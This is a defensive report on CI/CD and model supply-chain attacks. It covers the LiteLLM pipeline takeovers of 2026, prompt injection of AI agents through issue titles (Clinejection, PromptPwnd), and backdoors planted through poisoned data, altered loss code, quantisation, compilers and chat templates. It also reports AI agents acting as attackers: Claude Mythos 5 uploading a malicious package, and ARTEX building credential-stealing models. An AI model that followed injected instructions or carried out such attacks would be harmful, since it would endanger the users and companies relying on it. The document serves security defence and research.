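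The best-known example is the attack on SolarWinds, a US company whose Orion software monitors computer networks. In 2020 attackers had a program on the company's build server that detected when the server began to compile Orion. The program swapped in a source file that contained a backdoor and put the original back afterwards. SolarWinds signed the result with its real key and sent it out as a routine update, which up to 18,000 customers installed, including US government departments. Neither reviewing the code in the repository nor checking the signature would have revealed the backdoor, because the repository was clean and the signature was valid. The security company FireEye discovered the attack in December 2020 after finding the same intruders in its own network.

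Gheist's operators now look for such machines. McCarthy and Ramati report that on 19 October 2026, one version of the tool gained a second job for self-hosted runners. It searched the machine for 31 kinds of token, including keys for Hugging Face, a site from which many developers download model weights. A Hugging Face key that allows uploads would let a thief replace a model that other companies build on. The job also tried to break out of its container and search the host computer. Bugs stopped parts of the job from working.

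Caches cause a similar problem even when every machine is new. A pipeline saves downloaded packages in a cache so the next run doesn't have to fetch them again. If a minor workflow and the release workflow share the cache, anyone who controls the minor one can plant files that the release workflow will use, as the Ultralytics attacker did. A release job that starts on a fresh machine, ignores the cache and checks the digest of everything it downloads avoids both problems. It takes longer, but the provider releases a model only once a month, so the delay would matter little.

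### How common these weaknesses are

Most projects leave at least one of these routes open. *Beyond the YAML File* (2026) cites an earlier finding that fewer than 3% of repositories refer to actions by commit hash, as recommended. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found that 71.2% of workflows don't state what their automatic GitHub token may do, so the token gets the repository's default permissions, which can include the right to change the code. The danger is smaller in newer repositories because GitHub made read-only access their default in 2023.

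Both figures measure missing precautions, which matter only if an attacker gets code onto the runner. Serious errors are much rarer. The 2025 study found few high-severity violations, and Davison (2026), in *GitHub Actions workflows house potential security issues*, reports that the security company Kaspersky reviewed GitHub's most popular repositories and found eight with critical misconfigurations, though projects that popular can reach many users.

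Projects that fix a weakness in a workflow often fix only one copy. Software companies commonly keep a separate branch for each version that customers still use, and each branch has its own workflow files. *Missing Security-Fix Backporting for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) checked whether 69,865 security fixes from 24,238 projects had reached each project's release branches. The weakness remained in 47.3% of the 474,490 release branches, and in 74.0% of those that contained the workflow file.

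| Weakness fixed on the main branch | Release branches with that workflow where it remained |
|---|---|
| Token left on the runner's disk | 93.6% |
| Actions named by a movable tag | 91.6% |
| Excessive token permissions | 81.7% |
| Untrusted text inserted into commands | 66.4% |
| Dangerous triggers | 33.0% |

Ma and colleagues found that 46.5% of branches with commits in the previous six months were still vulnerable, so abandoned branches don't explain the result. Developers deliberately carried a fix over in only 19,476 cases, with a median delay of 243 days. The researchers used an automated scanner and checked its output by hand on 200 files, where 96.8% of its warnings were correct. A correct warning doesn't mean the weakness was exploitable at the time. For example, the moved tags of tj-actions harmed only projects that ran the action while the malicious code was in place.

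This matters to providers of safety-related products because their customers upgrade slowly. If some control rooms stay on last year's version of the emergency-call tool, the provider has to build security updates from last year's branch, and that branch may still contain last year's workflow.

Software can help with repairs. Ma and colleagues built a tool that automatically transfers fixes between branches, and it produced a fix that passed the scanner for 67.9% of 12,000 real files. Copying the original edit worked for 18.0%. *Granite* (2025) limits excessive permissions by setting them separately for each step, so a third-party action no longer gets the same rights as every other step in its job.

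### When an AI agent works in the pipeline

Many projects now let an AI agent review proposed changes or sort incoming issues, the bug reports and requests that users post. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) found 13,392 workflows that call an AI-assisted action directly. The agent runs on the runner, often with a repository token and permission to execute commands.

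A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. In an attack called prompt injection, someone posts an issue containing a sentence addressed to the agent, which the agent may follow. This resembles inserting untrusted text into shell commands, except that nobody has a complete fix. Passing an issue's title through a variable keeps the shell from running it as a command, but an agent that sorts issues has to read the title to do its job.

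Aikido described the pattern in December 2025 and called it PromptPwnd. The company found vulnerable workflows built on tools from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, at least five of them at Fortune 500 companies. Google's repository for its Gemini coding tool had the flaw, which Google fixed within four days.

A more serious case followed at Cline, a company that makes an AI coding assistant. Cline had an agent that read each new issue and could run commands. On 9 February 2026 the security researcher Adnan Khan published an attack on it, which he called Clinejection. An instruction in an issue's title could make the agent install a package of the attacker's choice. That package could fill the shared cache with altered files, and the release workflow would load them and expose its publishing tokens. Eight days later someone used one of Cline's tokens to publish a version of Cline's command-line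 tool that also installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, on users' computers. It was downloaded about 4,000 times before Cline withdrew it eight hours later. The attack showed that a person with no access to the repository could use an issue title to get the tokens needed to publish a release, through an agent and a cache that the team probably regarded as harmless.

How far such an attack gets depends heavily on the settings. *GitInject* (2026) tested prompt injection on the vendors' own workflows for AI agents. The researchers left all but one of the GitHub configurations as published. The exception was the Gemini workflow, where the original trigger gives no secrets to an outsider's pull request, so they changed it to pull_request_target, an option that Google documents with a security warning. GitHub's default therefore still offers protection to teams that keep it. The attacks also worked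 on a GitLab pipeline and on an agent on Hugging Face that the researchers had set up themselves, so the problem isn't limited to GitHub.

Agents also write code, and each one that can change a repository needs a token that somebody could steal. wfx-loot collects tokens for AI tools, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Cursor, along with other secrets. The volume of agents' work may also make attacks harder to notice, since a team that sees failed runs every day has less reason to look closely at another. *Reliability of AI Bots Footprints in GitHub Actions CI/CD Workflows* (Ghafoor and Bangash, 2026) analysed 61,837 pipeline runs started by five AI agents' pull requests and found that repositories with more frequent contributions from agents had lower success rates. The correlation doesn't show that the agents caused the failures, since projects that use agents heavily may differ in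 other ways.

An AI model can also be the attacker. Anthropic disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository during a cybersecurity test that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet.

Nobody can guarantee that an agent will ignore a hidden instruction, so the practical defence is to limit what it can do if it obeys. The provider could let an agent sort fault reports from control rooms, as long as its job holds no secrets, writes to no shared cache and has a token that can only read the repository. If the agent proposes a change to the code, a person has to approve it. Approval is a weaker safeguard for changes to the pipeline itself, given that developers in Ghaleb's study merged about two-thirds of the agents' edits to CI/CD configuration. The provider could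 reserve those edits for one or two people who know what each gate is for.

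## What happened when LiteLLM's release pipeline was taken over twice in 2026?

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that companies run between their own software and the AI models it calls. Developers send every request to the gateway in the same format, and the gateway forwards it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or a model on the company's own servers, while tracking spending and keeping logs. The gateway needs the company's keys to those services, which *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes as the most valuable keys in an AI system. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) calls LiteLLM the most popular open-source gateway for language models. Anyone who can publish a malicious version of it can therefore collect many companies' keys at once.

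In March 2026, attackers stole LiteLLM's publishing credentials and uploaded malicious versions themselves. LiteLLM then rebuilt its pipeline so that it no longer stored such credentials. In October, an unidentified attacker made the new pipeline build, sign and publish another malicious version.

### March: a scanner that could read the publishing keys

LiteLLM's pipeline, like the emergency-call provider's, included a security scan. The scan used Trivy, an open-source tool that attackers had compromised, so the scan ran their code.

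In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), blame three weaknesses. The pipeline didn't pin the Trivy scanner to a specific version, so it picked up the compromised one automatically. Every step shared one environment on CircleCI, so the scanner could read data meant for other steps. That environment also held long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and two container registries. The attack depended on all three weaknesses. If the pipeline had pinned an older version of Trivy, it wouldn't have run the malicious code. In an isolated step, the code would have found no publishing credentials, and short-lived ones would probably have expired before anyone could use them.

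According to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*, a group called TeamPCP used the stolen PyPI token to publish LiteLLM 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. As in the SolarWinds attack, the main version of the source code stayed clean. The second release added a .pth file, which Python runs every time it starts, even for a program that doesn't use LiteLLM.

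A bug in the malware led to its discovery. The .pth file set off a runaway chain of new processes, which crashed a system at FutureSearch, a company that uses LiteLLM, and its researchers found the malware at 11:48. Without the crash, the packages might have stayed online much longer. The attackers then tried to disrupt the response. At 12:44 they used a botnet to flood the GitHub discussion of the malware with spam, and they used hijacked maintainer accounts to close the discussion as "not planned".

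Dholakia and Jaff say the packages were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, which blocked installation. This doesn't fit Integrity360's timeline, which puts the discovery at 11:48. Forty minutes after the second upload was 11:32, and FutureSearch says that one of its engineers was the first to flag the release. If 11:48 is right, the first version was available for at least 69 minutes. Longer estimates may include the time until the packages were deleted, which LiteLLM and PyPI had finished by 16:00, more than five hours after the first upload. A company checking its own machines should treat the whole period from 10:39 to 16:00 as suspect.

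*LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the March releases may have exposed credentials at more than 2,500 organisations and in hundreds of thousands of pipelines. These figures estimate possible exposure, and the number of actual thefts may be much lower. LiteLLM was only one of Trivy's users, and the Trivy compromise also led to a breach at the European Commission, which proposed the AI Act.

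### The rebuilt pipeline

Within days LiteLLM replaced the affected credentials and deleted about 6,000 open branches, which attackers could have misused. It brought in Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, to investigate. A second security firm, Veria Labs, reviewed the last 20 versions and found no sign of tampering.

On 30 March LiteLLM published version 1.83.0 from a new pipeline, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). Dholakia (2026), in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, and the earlier town hall post describe the main changes:

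- Security scans and unit tests ran in isolated environments.
- A separate repository handled releases, which made the release credentials harder to reach.
- Trusted publishing replaced the stored PyPI password with short-lived tokens.
- Workflows named every GitHub action by a fixed commit. LiteLLM planned to do the same for its other pipeline dependencies and to wait before adopting new versions.
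- Nobody could move a Docker version tag after publication, and LiteLLM signed its images.

LiteLLM also required an authorised engineer to start each release and a special account to approve it. That account worked only from a physical device in LiteLLM's office.

These changes dealt with all three weaknesses from March. On 8 September LiteLLM also announced an updated SOC 2 Type 2 report, in which an outside auditor assesses how a company's controls worked over a period of months. By then, a key that LiteLLM had accidentally published in May had been usable for more than three months. Such an audit doesn't test every key a company has issued, so the report does little to protect customers from one that staff forgot.

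### October: from a forgotten key to a signed release

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) gives LiteLLM's final account of the second attack. On 27 May someone committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to LiteLLM's Agent Platform, an experimental system whose AI agents proposed changes to code. Staff soon noticed, overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. The file was still accessible because GitHub can still show an overwritten commit to anyone who knows its hash.

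LiteLLM gave the agents a GitHub token so they could propose their changes. The token came from the account of its GitHub organisation's owner and carried the owner's full rights over every repository. LiteLLM could have created a separate account that was only allowed to propose changes. On 10 October the attacker entered the platform with the master key and copied the token. GitHub normally asks owners to confirm their identity again before sensitive changes, but it didn't here because the token came from a command-line login that had already passed the two-factor check.

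That evening the attacker added workflows to temporary branches in two repositories. The workflows sent the pipeline's secrets, including the GitHub tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights, to an outside address. LiteLLM had removed its stored PyPI password after March but left these personal tokens where a workflow could read them. The attacker deleted the records of both runs within minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026).

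Eleven days later, the attacker proposed a change to the release repository that would make it fetch LiteLLM's code from a different source. The repository's strict approval rule blocked the merge, even though the attacker held tokens for three accounts, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the protection and push the change directly. The pipeline now fetched its code from "Berri-AI/litellm", a lookalike of the real "BerriAI/litellm".

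The release still needed one person to start it and another to approve it. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had suspended the office-device rule so that it could publish more often, which meant any two engineers could fill those roles. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. The rest of the day's timeline comes from Jensen and Wang and The Hacker News.

| Time on 21 October (UTC) | Event |
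|---|---|
| 10:08–11:08 | The attacker overrides branch protection and redirects the release |
| 11:39 | The pipeline publishes version 1.107.0 to PyPI |
| 11:46 | The pipeline publishes the container images |
| 11:53 | The attacker starts deleting the records of the release runs |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reports the attack |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM's staff learn of the malicious release |
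| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the package |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing the images or redirecting their tags to clean ones |

The package was available for an hour and 44 minutes, and the images for just over two and a half hours. Machluf reported the attack 27 minutes after the upload, but LiteLLM took most of another hour to notice because it was not yet 6 a.m. Pacific time. Removing the images took longer because colleagues had to wake the people with access to the Docker registry.

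Deleting the run records hid the preparations only briefly, as Zanki (2026) reported in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran* two days after the release that the first workflows had run on 10 October. If LiteLLM had noticed the deleted runs at the time, it would have had 11 days to replace the stolen tokens.

### How each control performed

On the evening of the attack, LiteLLM wrote that the attacker "had to compromise multiple independent security controls". It later warned that its early statements contained errors, and Jensen and Wang concede that the owner's token alone could have removed the approval rule. The controls were much less independent than they looked, because one token could switch off several of them. A single pipeline takeover can defeat every gate in the same way.

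| Control | Result in October | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strict approval of changes to the release repository | Held at first, then bypassed | It blocked the proposed change, but the owner's token could switch it off |
| Separate release repository | Bypassed | The owner's token covered every repository |
| Release approval by two engineers | Bypassed | GitHub counted two stolen tokens as two people |
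| Trusted publishing | Bypassed | The official workflow received a valid PyPI token |
| Signed images | Bypassed | The official pipeline signed the malicious image |
| Approval from the office device | Not tested | LiteLLM had suspended the rule that week |
| Isolated scans and tests | Not tested | The attacker didn't use a compromised scanner or test tool |
| Fixed versions of actions and dependencies | Not tested | The attacker didn't use a compromised dependency |
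| Fixed Docker version tags | Not tested | The attacker published a new version and left the old ones alone |

The untested controls may still be good. They address the route TeamPCP took in March, and the same attack would probably fail against the new pipeline. Trusted publishing also gave some protection. There was no PyPI password to steal, so the attacker had to go through the release repository, which took about an hour and left traces.

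Restoring the suspended device rule might not have stopped the attack, though suspending it looks like the most damaging mistake of that week. Jensen and Wang believe the attacker used two engineers' identities to avoid conspicuous entries in the audit log, when they could have used the owner's token to remove the rule. The attacker had already made one conspicuous change by overriding branch protection, and LiteLLM's staff didn't react until after the release. With the device rule in force, the attacker would probably have needed one more conspicuous change.

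A signing device would protect much more if the rule requiring it were enforced outside GitHub. The emergency-call provider could arrange this because it supplies the software at both ends. Each control room's server could reject any image not signed by a device that no GitHub account can operate. LiteLLM can't impose such a rule on everyone who downloads its package.

Two simpler measures would have interrupted the attack much earlier. Revoking the master key in May would have closed this route into the Agent Platform. Limiting the platform's token to proposing changes would have prevented the attacker from overriding the release repository's protection. An alert about the disabled protection would have helped less, because it would have arrived at about three or four in the morning Pacific time, but someone on call would still have had at least half an hour to stop the release.

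LiteLLM's users had fewer options. A signature check would have accepted the October image, although a stricter rule about which repository the code came from might have rejected it. Pinning the version worked better. Cornelißen reports that the tags "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable" all pointed to malicious images, whereas a server set to pull an earlier version by number or digest would have been safe.

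Waiting a day before upgrading would have avoided all three malicious versions, but waiting also delays bug fixes. After March, FutureSearch routinely stayed a release or two behind. It later deployed an old version with a bug that affected its billing, three weeks after LiteLLM had fixed it in its main code.

### The repairs

LiteLLM first locked its public registries. It then removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account it was sure the attacker hadn't touched, and began revoking every token at every internal system and supplier. Jensen and Wang say they assumed the attacker had taken all the tokens, which avoids repeating May's mistake, when staff listed the exposed keys and missed one.

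On 23 October LiteLLM replaced the key that signed its images. Its *Docker Image Security Guide* tells users to trust the old key only on images published before version 1.107.0, so anyone checking an older image must also know when it was published. Since 15 November LiteLLM has signed releases without a stored key. Each release run receives a short-lived certificate tied to the official release workflow, and a public log records the signature.

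The new method leaves no signing key to steal, but the October attacker didn't need to steal one. The official workflow ran, so it would have received a certificate under the new method.

On 2 November LiteLLM announced changes to how often it publishes releases. These could matter as much as the new signatures, because the company had relaxed its approval rule in order to release more often. Later that month LiteLLM reported that Trail of Bits, a security firm, had finished searching the gateway's own code for vulnerabilities. The review should make the product safer, but neither of the 2026 attacks used a flaw in the product.

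### What the malware took

According to Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, the October version contained two malicious programs that both ran whenever Python started. One stole credentials, and the other gave the attacker remote access to the machine. According to Cornelißen, the credential stealer collected keys for cloud accounts and servers, pipeline secrets, passwords saved in browsers, tokens for AI coding tools, and the keys to AI services that the gateway kept in its database.

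*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to the cloud security company Wiz, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload to see which AI models each account could use. A company that replaced its keys the next morning could already have been too late to prevent their use.

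Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious package. Martin writes that the attack may have hit tens of thousands of users, but the download count can't show how many machines the malware infected. The count can overstate infections, because a pipeline that reinstalls its packages for every job can download the same version dozens of times a day, and security companies download new releases to inspect them. It can also understate them, because a company might download the package once, build it into an image and run that image on hundreds of servers.

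The March and October malware both stole credentials and opened remote access, and nobody has reported an altered AI model in either case. Jensen and Wang found that the attacker mostly searched LiteLLM's internal systems for keys to AI services. Someone with remote access to a training machine could have changed the weights stored there, but this attacker seems to have wanted to use other people's models rather than change them.

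## What can a compromised pipeline do to the model itself?

Someone who took over the emergency-call provider's pipeline could change how the tool ranks calls, at any stage from the training data to the configuration file on a control room's server. Researchers have shown how to change a model's behaviour at most of those stages, almost always in a laboratory. Real attackers have mostly used model files to deliver ordinary malware. In the clearest case where they changed what a model wrote, they did not change its weights.

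Most of the laboratory attacks install a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Researchers usually report both the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants, and ordinary accuracy, which is the model's score on inputs without the trigger. The attacker tries to leave ordinary accuracy unchanged to avoid suspicion.

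### Poisoned training data

An attacker can put a backdoor in a model by adding examples to its training data. If the provider's data included enough calls with a particular background tone, all labelled as non-urgent, the model could learn to give any call with that tone a low score. An attacker who controls the pipeline can add these examples after staff have reviewed the data.

Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a language model with 13 billion parameters (weights), 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 were enough. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data.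 Each poisoned document contained normal text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, and a rise of 50 means the text is noticeably degraded. In a second experiment, a trigger made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German almost every time, while the model kept to English without the trigger.

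The provider fine-tunes an existing model, and Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model, so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed when they raised the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000. The poisoned model did about as well on standard benchmarks as an unpoisoned one.

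A fixed number of poisoned examples is harder to find in a larger dataset. Suppose an attacker adds 250 calls to the provider's data and a reviewer listens to 1,000 calls at random. If the dataset has 200,000 calls, the reviewer has a 71% chance of hearing at least one poisoned call. If it has 2 million, the chance is 12%. The reviewer would also have to notice that the label was wrong. Nobody has tested how many examples it takes to poison an urgency model, so the number could be quite different from 250.

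These are laboratory results, and the backdoors were simple. The researchers didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the safety training that normally follows. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language switch, so a backdoor in the provider's downloaded speech model might fade during fine-tuning. Poisoned calls in the provider's own data are more dangerous because no clean training follows them.

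### Altered training code

Training works by reducing the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are. Whoever controls the code that computes the loss controls what the model learns, even if the data are clean.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, changed only that code. During training, their version makes copies of some inputs, adds the trigger and gives the copies the attacker's labels. It then combines two losses:

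loss = α₀ × (loss on the ordinary task) + α₁ × (loss on the backdoor task)

The weights α₀ and α₁ add up to 1, and the code adjusts them automatically so that the model learns both tasks. The attacker never has to see the training data or the finished model, so they could hide the code in a public library and wait for other people to train with it.

| Ordinary task | What the trigger does | Ordinary accuracy, before and after | Attack success, before and after |
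|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects, trained from scratch | a small pixel pattern makes any image a "hen" | 65.3%, 65.3% | 0%, 99% |
| Recognising objects, fine-tuned | a toy in the scene makes any image a "hen" | 69.1%, 68.7% | 0%, 99% |
| Counting faces | one changed pixel makes the model identify people | 87.3%, 86.9% | 4%, 62% |
| Rating film reviews | a director's name makes any review positive | 91.4%, 91.3% | 53%, 98% |

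The first three experiments used ResNet18, a small image model, and the last used RoBERTa, a small language model. The film-review backdoor is the most worrying for emergency calls, because the attacker doesn't have to alter the input. A similar backdoor could respond to the name of a housing estate, and residents would trigger it whenever they gave their address.

The extra computation makes training slower and uses more memory. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov thought few users would notice, because most don't know how long a run should take. The attacker can also reduce the extra computation by altering only a tenth of the training batches, or by waiting until training is nearly finished. But the provider retrains the same model every month, so it can compare each run with earlier ones. An unexplained increase in training time would be worth investigating.

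Reading the code would reveal the attack, but automated tests in 2020 were unlikely to catch it. The tests in three popular libraries checked only that the loss had the right dimensions, not that its value was correct.

This result is six years old, and tampering with the loss has still been shown only in the lab. Attackers have since reached machines that train models, for example through Ultralytics, but the code they planted in that case mined cryptocurrency. Later research looked at attacks on the steps after training, which checking the data and training code would not reveal.

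### Model files that run code

When training ends, the pipeline saves the model's weights to a file. Some file formats can also hold instructions that run when a program loads the file. Python's pickle format, which many developers used for years, stores instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and an attacker can add others.

Attackers do this in practice. According to heise online, the security company ReversingLabs found models on Hugging Face in 2025 that opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker send commands to the victim's computer. The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) reports hundreds of malicious entries on Hugging Face and ClawHub, a site that hosts add-ons for AI agents.

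Some attackers include a malicious program with the model. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a copy of an OpenAI release to which attackers had added a loading script that installed password-stealing malware on Windows computers. The page showed more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it.

In November 2026 an AI agent carried out such an attack. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises a report by the security company JFrog. On 24 November a new account published what looked like a tuned version of Meta's Llama model but contained a program that steals credentials. JFrog concluded with high confidence that ARTEX, a hacking agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had built, uploaded and tested it. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

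The fake model could run its code in three ways:

- Its configuration file pointed to the attacker's Python files. These ran if the user had turned on a setting called trust_remote_code, which lets a model bring its own code.
- Two pickle files contained the same program. PyTorch, the most widely used library for training neural networks, has blocked such files by default since version 2.6.
- A template for formatting prompts tried to break out of its restricted environment. Hugging Face's own library blocks this, but some model servers process templates without that protection.

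Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine. The program worked and published the agent's API key and database password on Hugging Face. Five hours later the account, under a new name, uploaded a second model, which seemed to target a particular model-serving platform. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign that the program had reached a real victim.

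The second model had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning on it. Safer file formats therefore offer only limited protection. Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, stores only numbers and a description of how to arrange them, so loading the weights can't run hidden code. But a model can still run code if its configuration points to a separate Python file. The provider also needs to refuse that code, or read it first and pin the exact version it read.

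All of these attackers used the model as a container for malware, and none of them is known to have changed how a working model behaves. But a malicious base model that runs code on the training machine could also rewrite the weights of the provider's own model, the evaluation set or the test report. Attackers don't seem to do this yet, even when they might have the chance. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its production systems. *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* (Underhill, 2026) reports that a malicious dataset had run code in the company's data pipeline, but that there was no evidence of changes to public models.

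### Behaviour that appears after quantisation

Quantisation rounds each weight to one of a small set of permitted values. If those values are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3. An attacker could therefore change a weight from 0.34 to 0.26 without affecting the quantised model. With billions of weights, an attacker has enough room to make a model that behaves well at full precision but becomes harmful when someone quantises it.

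*Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) described this kind of attack. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) applied it to large language models in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*. They first trained a model to write insecure code. They then worked out how far each weight could move without changing its rounded value, and retrained the model to write secure code while keeping every weight within its range. The table shows the results for two of the four models they attacked in this way. The security score is the share of the model's code completions without a vulnerability, in tests covering four types of flaw. HumanEval is a standard programming test.

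| Model | Version | Security score | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-3b | original | 70.5% | 20.2% |
| StarCoder-3b | attacked, full precision | 82.6% | 23.6% |
| StarCoder-3b | attacked, after 8-bit quantisation | 2.8% | 19.8% |
| Phi-2 | original | 78.2% | 51.3% |
| Phi-2 | attacked, full precision | 98.0% | 48.7% |
| Phi-2 | attacked, after 8-bit quantisation | 18.5% | 43.6% |

At full precision, both attacked models wrote safer code than the originals, so a careful user might have preferred them. Quantising the models then made most of their code insecure, even without a trigger. Their general programming ability fell much less, by under one percentage point for StarCoder-3b and about eight for Phi-2 compared with the originals.

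The 2024 attack and the two that followed it are all laboratory work. The first worked on simple rounding methods. In 2025 *Mind the Gap* extended it to GGUF, a family of more complex formats that many people use to run models on their own computers. The extended attack worked on three language models and nine GGUF variants. According to the AI security company Pillar Security, Hugging Face hosted more than 180,000 quantised models in January 2026, and about 88% of them used GGUF. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) changed the training method so that one phase adds the harmful behaviour and another removes it from the full-precision model only.

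An outside attacker who published such a speech model probably couldn't control the effect of quantisation at the provider, because the provider trains the model further first. That training would move many weights out of the ranges the attacker had calculated. Someone inside the pipeline could avoid this problem by making the change after training. The provider tests the quantised file, so its gates would measure a fault that affects every call, but a fault that also needed a trigger could still get past them.

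### Backdoors added by a compiler

Many teams also compile their models into programs that run fast on a particular type of processor. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) altered TVM, a widely used compiler for AI models, so that it added a backdoor to every model it compiled. The compiled program checks each input for a trigger and, if it finds one, replaces the model's answer with the attacker's. The weights stay the same, so inspecting them does not reveal the backdoor.

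One of the models flagged harmful text. Its trigger was the spacing between uses of the word "and", which a reader would hardly notice. Seven uses with nine possible gaps for each give 9⁷, or about 4.8 million, patterns. The chosen pattern didn't occur anywhere in Wikipedia, so a test set would almost certainly not contain it. The attack succeeded every time on both text and image models and didn't affect accuracy on ordinary inputs. In the compiled text model, the backdoor added about 600 lines to tens of thousands of lines of code.

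*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) showed that an official, unmodified compiler can activate a backdoor in a model that an attacker has prepared. Computers round the result of each calculation, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). Compilers reorder calculations to save time, which in these tests changed the models' outputs by about a millionth or less. The researchers built models that amplify this difference when an input contains the attacker's trigger, so the backdoor works only in the compiled version.

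They tested six image classifiers with three compilers, on both CPUs and GPUs. Before compilation, the trigger worked no more often than chance, and four backdoor detectors found nothing unusual. After compilation, it worked on 96.6% to 100% of inputs. Preparing the model slightly reduced its accuracy. One classifier, normally 93.0% accurate, lost 0.3 percentage points on one type of processor and 3 on the other. The compiled and uncompiled versions gave the same answer almost every time on inputs without the trigger, so comparing them on such inputs wouldn't expose the backdoor. The method also worked on two language models.

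Chen and colleagues then examined 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face. In 31, they found inputs for which compilation changed the answer without any attacker involved. They had searched for inputs on which the model's top two answers were almost tied. In the emergency-call tool, compilation might push a call that scored 0.6999999 over a 0.7 cut-off, but few calls would score that close to it.

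No one has found a compiler backdoor of either kind in real-world use. Such an attack is plausible, though, because attackers have repeatedly compromised open-source packages that AI developers use. Clifford and colleagues therefore urge users of safety-critical models to reject precompiled models and any proprietary compiler they can't verify.

### Changes at deployment

**Swapped weights.** Someone with a publishing token could replace the current model with an old version. The old version would have a valid signature and rank calls reasonably well, but it would still have any faults the provider had since corrected. An attacker can also do harm by changing only part of a model. Clifford and colleagues cite a 2021 attack that overwrote some of an image model's weights on the machine where it was running. The attack succeeded on 96.1% of inputs containing the trigger and reduced ordinary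 accuracy by 0.3%. This too was a laboratory result, and the attacker needed some control over the machine's operating system.

**Changed preprocessing.** Code outside the model prepares every input. In the emergency-call tool, it converts telephone audio into the form the model expects. If an attacker changed this code to drop the first ten seconds of each call, the model would often miss the words "he's not breathing", even though its weights would be identical to the tested ones.

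Attackers have used a similar method on language models. These models rely on a chat template, a short script that arranges the user's message and any instructions into one text for the model to read. GGUF model files contain this template. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that malspark, a security research project, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories and found five models with malicious templates. Users had downloaded these models 2,428 times by 27 November 2026.

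In two of the models, the template instructed the model to begin every reply with a command. A user who pasted that command into a Windows terminal would start a remote-control program hidden at the end of the model file. In the other three, the template added a false instruction for AI agents to download and run a script whenever a message contained "What is". The attackers changed what these models wrote without changing their weights.

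The first two models had clean templates when they went online, and their publisher added malicious templates on 26 November. A company that inspected the template the day before and downloaded the latest version after the change would have received a different model from the one it checked. Hugging Face has since disabled all five models, but *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 28 November that a copy was still available on Ollama, another site for downloading models.

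Five in 3.27 million is a very low rate, but the scan looked for malicious templates and hidden programs. It couldn't have found backdoors in the weights, so the result is little evidence of how common those are. Pillar Security, which tested template backdoors on 18 models and four programs for running them, points out that a template is readable text, so a reviewer can easily see the added condition. Few teams, however, review templates as they would code.

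**Moved thresholds.** The simplest change requires no knowledge of AI. An attacker who can edit the configuration file can raise the urgency cut-off from its usual 0.70. The table uses invented figures to show what might happen on the provider's evaluation set.

| Cut-off | Life-threatening calls missed, of 1,000 | Ordinary calls moved to the front, of 19,000 | Accuracy | Missed per day in a control room with 50 life-threatening calls |
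|---|---|---|---|---|
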